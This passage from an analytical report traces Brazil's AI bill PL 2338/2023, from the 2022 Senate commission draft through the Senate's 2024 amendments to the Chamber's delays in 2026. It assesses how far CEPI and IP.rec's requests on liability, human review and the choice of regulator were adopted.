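Silva's idea that documented care should reduce liability also needs more detail. It fits easily with a fault-based rule, but under strict liability a careful company still has to pay for the harm it causes. The law would have to specify whether care reduces the compensation it owes or only a regulator's fine.

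The submission would require impact assessments before, during and after a system's use, covering social, environmental, health and economic effects. It does not limit them to high-risk systems, so the duty could apply to a spelling checker. It would also require ethics committees at organisations that mainly develop AI and at those whose AI-based decisions significantly affect people, with no exemption for small firms. In his testimony, Silva had spoken of encouraging committees rather than requiring them.

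Organisations would document everything they did to reduce risks and keep the records for a fixed period, for example at least two years. The submission suggests a similar period for the data behind the model, to improve audits, and would let authorities extend both periods. It does not specify when the two years begin. If they begin when a company writes the record, the company could delete it while the system is still in use.

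CEPI and IP.rec supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules, with supervision and for a limited time. They cited the Central Bank's successful experience. They also suggested that a test version might not be subject to strict liability under the consumer code, but they did not explain how someone harmed by the test would then be compensated.

They left open whether AI needed a new regulator. One option was to turn the ANPD into a regulatory agency with a specialised AI directorate. Any regulator would need its own revenue, independence in its decisions and participation from different sectors. Coalizão Direitos na Rede questioned whether Brazil should keep creating an authority for each new technology, but feared that without an independent body the law would have no effect in practice.

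### What the commission adopted

The commission approved its report unanimously on 1 December 2022 and delivered it to Pacheco five days later. The draft bill in Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) combines rights for people affected by AI with duties that increase with a system's risk. It also replaces the definition in PL 21/2020, dropping the test of learning to perceive the environment. On most subjects it is closer to the CEPI and IP.rec submission than to the Chamber's bill:

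| Subject | CEPI and IP.rec's request | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | At least high risk | Continuous remote identification in public spaces only under a specific federal law, with a court order and in listed cases |
| Human review | Throughout a system's life | A right to request it for decisions with significant effects, unless it is demonstrably impossible |
| Liability | No fault-based liability | Strict for high-risk systems; presumed fault for others |
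| Impact assessments | Before, during and after use | Mandatory for high-risk systems, with regular updates |
| Ethics committees | Mandatory for some organisations | Internal governance mandatory, but no specific duty to create a committee |
| Records | Kept for a fixed period, such as two years | Documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, with no fixed period |
| Sandboxes | Where necessary, within the law's general rules | The regulator may authorise them |
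| Regulator | Possibly the ANPD, with guarantees of independence | An authority that the executive would choose |

Presumed fault means that the company pays unless it proves it did nothing wrong. This helps the victim, but it is still fault-based liability, so the commission did not fully accept the request. The draft makes developers and operators of high-risk systems pay according to their part in the harm. The patient with the missed tumour could therefore still face a dispute over each company's share. Where the consumer code applied, the patient could claim the full amount from one supplier, because the code makes suppliers jointly liable.

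The draft also allows different treatment for legitimate reasons of equality, which leaves room for affirmative action. Its approach to trade secrets resembles Silva's preferred option. Companies would send the regulator an impact assessment covering the system's logic, its tests and the measures against harm, but would not routinely have to hand over the whole system. They would publish the assessment's conclusions, with protection for trade secrets.

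These similarities are weak evidence of CEPI's influence, because other groups made many of the same requests and the commission also studied the European Union's proposed AI law. The explanatory memorandum attributes the strict rule on biometric identification to the dangers described in "multiple contributions", without naming CEPI. The report's appendices contain extracts from the hearings and written contributions, probably including CEPI's, since Mendes said the commission had compiled every submission. Their inclusion would show only that the commission had received CEPI's evidence.

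## PL 2338/2023 and CEPI's influence on it, 2023 to 2026

Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the commission's draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. On 15 August the Senate created the CTIA, a temporary committee on AI, to examine it together with PL 21/2020 and the other AI bills, according to a report by the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes. The committee worked on the bill for almost 16 months and changed several parts that mattered most to CEPI and IP.rec.

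### How the 2023 text worked

As introduced, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) sorted AI systems by the harm their use could cause. It banned a few uses because their risk was "excessive". These included subliminal techniques that push people towards dangerous behaviour, systems that exploit people's age or disability to the same end, and government scores that unfairly limit access to services because of someone's social behaviour. Its list of 14 high-risk purposes included hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, the courts, policing and border control. The regulator could add to the list after consulting the public.

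Developers had to assess the risk of every system before releasing it, and keep a record even when they concluded that the risk was not high. The company that would gain most from a low rating therefore made the first decision, but the regulator could reclassify the system, and companies risked penalties for a false or incomplete assessment.

For high-risk systems, companies also had to keep documentation and automatic logs and take measures against bias. The people supervising such a system had to be able to ignore or reverse its results, or switch it off.

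Companies also had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, using a team that had technical and legal knowledge and worked independently. For a credit-scoring program, the team would list the foreseeable risks, estimate how many applicants an error could affect and how badly, test for discrimination, reduce the risks it found and monitor those that remained. The team also had to record the system's benefits. This partly met CEPI and IP.rec's request that benefits be proven or provable, but the bill did not require proof.

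The bill placed extra obligations on public bodies, and this part came closest to the two organisations' request for specific rules on public policy. Before using a high-risk system, a welfare agency would have to hold a public consultation and explain what data the system uses and how it performed in tests. If the agency could not remove or substantially reduce the risks, it would have to stop using the system.

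People affected by AI could ask for an explanation, which the company had to give within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases. They could also contest any decision, recommendation or prediction that significantly affected them and ask for human review. Unlike the right in Article 20 of the LGPD, this one also covered recommendations to a human decision-maker, so a company could not have avoided a review by having an employee approve the recommendation with one click. If human review was demonstrably impossible, the company had to find another effective way to re-examine the case. A human had to make any decision that was hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life.

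Unlike PL 21/2020, the bill had penalties. The regulator could suspend a system or fine a company up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation.

### What the Senate changed

The Senate kept the risk levels but reduced the rights and duties attached to them. FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, explains in its guide to the Senate text, *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), that everyone affected by AI would have rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination. Only people affected by high-risk systems could demand an explanation, contest a decision or ask for human review.

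FIEMG defends this limit because human review of every automated decision would be expensive and complex. Those are good reasons not to require human review of film recommendations, but the 2023 text already limited the right to decisions with significant effects. The limit disadvantages people who are seriously harmed by a system that is not classed as high risk. For example, a program that screens tenants for a letting agency might fall outside the high-risk category and still leave a family without a home. The family could use Article 20 if the decision was fully automated, but the agency could respond with another automated check.

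The preliminary risk assessment also became voluntary. The minutes of the committee's last meeting on the bill, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), show that Gomes presented the change as a way to respect and encourage economic freedom. It saves work for companies with harmless products, but a company that wrongly considers its system low-risk may now have no record of how it reached that conclusion, and a regulator would need such a record.

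Other late changes concerned online platforms. Earlier committee drafts had classed some AI systems in internet applications as high risk, which the 2023 text had not. Gomes removed these systems from the high-risk list, saying the category was too vague and could affect freedom of expression. He also removed risks to the integrity of information and to the democratic process from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses. Senator Humberto Costa objected that duties on companies that produce information with AI are different from rules on people who spread it.

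Some parts of the bill became stricter in the Senate text. It would ban systems intended to produce or spread child sexual abuse material and require developers of general-purpose and generative AI with systemic risk to give other companies clear technical documentation.

The Senate dropped the rule that made companies strictly liable for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. Under its text, consumer cases fall under the consumer code and most others under the Civil Code. Courts must consider the system's autonomy and risk when deciding which kind of liability applies, and can shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim could not reasonably prove the case.

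The change matters most to people who are not consumers. A job applicant rejected by biased hiring software would have had a strict liability claim under the 2023 text, because that text classified hiring as high-risk. Under the Senate text, she would have to persuade a court that strict liability applies or that the employer should bear the burden of proof. Companies also have somewhat less certainty, because courts could treat similar systems differently.

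The bill's copyright rules, by contrast, became stricter. The 2023 text let research institutions, news organisations, museums and libraries use protected works for automated analysis, as long as the aim was not to reproduce and distribute the works, as the law firm Campos Thomaz (2023) explained. The Senate text would also make developers disclose which protected works they used and pay for commercial use, and would let rights holders refuse the use of their works.

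The 2023 text left the choice of regulator to the executive. The Senate text creates a national system for AI regulation and governance, the SIA, and makes the ANPD its coordinator, as the news site Brasil de Fato (2024) reported on the day of the vote. Existing sector regulators would do most of the regulating, and the ANPD would regulate directly only where there is none. The Central Bank would therefore probably oversee a bank's credit program, while the ANPD might oversee hiring software. This arrangement uses regulators' existing expertise, but a company with products in several sectors may face different interpretations of the same law.

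The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed it five days later with four senators recorded against. The Senate sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.

### Industry, rights groups and other participants

Brasil de Fato reported in early December 2024 that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta were still resisting the bill. Two days later Gomes said the CNI had indicated that it agreed with the text. He also thanked the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, the health industry, broadcasters and Coalizão Direitos na Rede for their support.

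The timing suggests that concessions helped to win over industry. In the final week Gomes accepted, fully or in part, amendments that removed internet applications from the high-risk list and emphasised the powers of sector regulators. He had also cut impact-assessment requirements that he considered excessive. But he rejected a proposal to add business representatives to the SIA, because he saw the SIA as a system for coordinating public bodies, and he kept the high-risk list open to additions.

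Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted stronger duties. Its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) argued that regulation was needed to stop AI from reproducing structural discrimination, and that transparency and diversity should begin at the design stage. In a joint contribution with other rights groups, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) objected to the committee's draft rules on police facial recognition, called its provisions on autonomous weapons surprisingly permissive, and asked it to restore parts of the original high-risk list. The network's support for the final text was therefore a compromise too.

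Artists had the most visible success. Senator Randolfe Rodrigues read out the names of dozens of artists, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres, who supported the report because of its copyright rules. Gomes also gave artists special thanks.

The research institute ITS Rio was more concerned about the process. Gomes's office presented a new draft on 24 April 2024, and ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) was ready by 8 May. The institute said the short deadline had kept it from analysing every issue, and asked for broad participation by citizens and industry in deciding what kind of regulation suits Brazil.

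The committee's September 2024 hearing on self-regulation had a narrow panel. The five speakers were Ronaldo Lemos of ITS Rio, a CNI lawyer, a lawyer who also teaches, and representatives of two Washington organisations, one of them a technology industry association. None came from CEPI, a trade union or a digital rights group. The topic naturally attracted business speakers, so this panel is weak evidence of who spoke at the committee's other hearings.

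In the Chamber, the internet steering committee, CGI.br, has submitted its own technical note. CGI.br, which brings together government, companies, civil society and academics, considers the bill crucial for innovation and for setting rights and duties along the whole AI supply chain.

### CEPI's requests in the two texts

CEPI and IP.rec sent their joint submission almost 11 months before Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023. It is a response to the commission and to PL 21/2020, so it should not be cited as CEPI's opinion of the later bill. It does allow a comparison between what the centre asked for and what each version contains:

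| Request in 2022 | 2023 text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| No fault-based liability | Partly adopted: strict for high-risk systems, presumed fault for others | Weakened: existing codes apply, and courts decide which kind of liability fits |
| Police facial recognition at least high risk | Adopted, with stricter limits on continuous identification in public | Altered: real-time identification in public banned, with exceptions |
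| Human review throughout a system's life | Altered: on request, for significant decisions | Narrowed to high-risk systems |
| Mandatory ethics committees in some organisations | Dropped | Still absent |
| Records kept for a fixed period | Altered: records mandatory, but no fixed period | Weakened: preliminary risk assessment no longer mandatory |
| An independent regulator, possibly the ANPD | Left to the executive | Partly adopted: the ANPD coordinates, but sector regulators lead |

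The committee rejected an amendment from Senator Mecias de Jesus that would have removed real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, including facial recognition, from the excessive-risk list, according to Senado Federal. The ban still leaves police considerable room, because it has exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and fugitives, and it does not cover face matching on recorded footage. In either case, a wrong match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

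Others also asked for most of the measures that CEPI and IP.rec sought. Coalizão Direitos na Rede had gone further on facial recognition, and IRIS had been more specific on strict liability. At the committee's final meeting, Costa called human review elementary for app workers who lose their accounts without knowing why, and said the text did not fully cover it. The European Union's proposed AI law already required documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems.

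The requests more particular to CEPI and IP.rec, such as mandatory ethics committees and a fixed period for keeping records, were less successful. If the submission had strongly influenced the drafters, some of its more unusual proposals would probably have survived. The result is more consistent with the centre having been one of many groups asking for similar things.

Alexandre Pacheco da Silva argued in his testimony, partly as his own opinion, that a company's care should count in its favour, and the 2023 text did include this idea. Under the bill, the regulator would consider whether a company had voluntarily joined a code of good practice when deciding on penalties, though joining would not reduce the compensation owed to a victim. The LGPD already had a similar rule for data protection fines, so the drafters could easily have taken the idea from there.

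The choice of regulator has other explanations. In July 2023 the ANPD published an analysis of the bill arguing that it should have the central role itself. In September 2025, Provisional Measure 1.317/2025 turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency, an option that CEPI and IP.rec had raised three years earlier. The government issued the measure alongside a new law on protecting children online, which gave the ANPD more work and was a more immediate reason for the change. The measure did not create the specialised AI directorate that the two organisations had suggested.

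Gomes's list of supporters does not include CEPI either, but he named only some of the organisations that had helped, so the centre may still have been involved. He did thank Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, which suggests that she was still directly connected to the drafting. A statement from her or another drafter that the submission had changed a particular article would be stronger evidence of CEPI's influence, as would distinctive wording from the submission in the bill.

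### The bill in the Chamber

In the Chamber, the bill went to a special committee chaired by Luisa Canziani, the rapporteur of PL 21/2020. As chair, she has more control over the schedule than over the bill's text, which is the responsibility of the new rapporteur, Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro.

The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted the committee to vote by 9 June 2026 and the full Chamber by the end of that month (PB Agora, *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho*, 2026). On 9 June, Ribeiro's report was unfinished and Motta ruled out a vote that week (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, 2026). Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). An agreement would matter because the Senate could reject the Chamber's changes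 and keep its own 2024 text.

By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies had no general AI law to follow but had to comply immediately with the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign.

Copyright remained in dispute. At a Senate debate, specialists and government representatives called for the law to protect journalism and creative work without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026).

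On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). A separate bill, PL 846/2026, would create a law on AI governance in the public sector, another subject on which CEPI and IP.rec had asked for specific rules. The deputies elected in October take office in February 2027. The Chamber normally shelves many unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but its rules exempt bills from the Senate, so PL 2338/2023 would remain under consideration.
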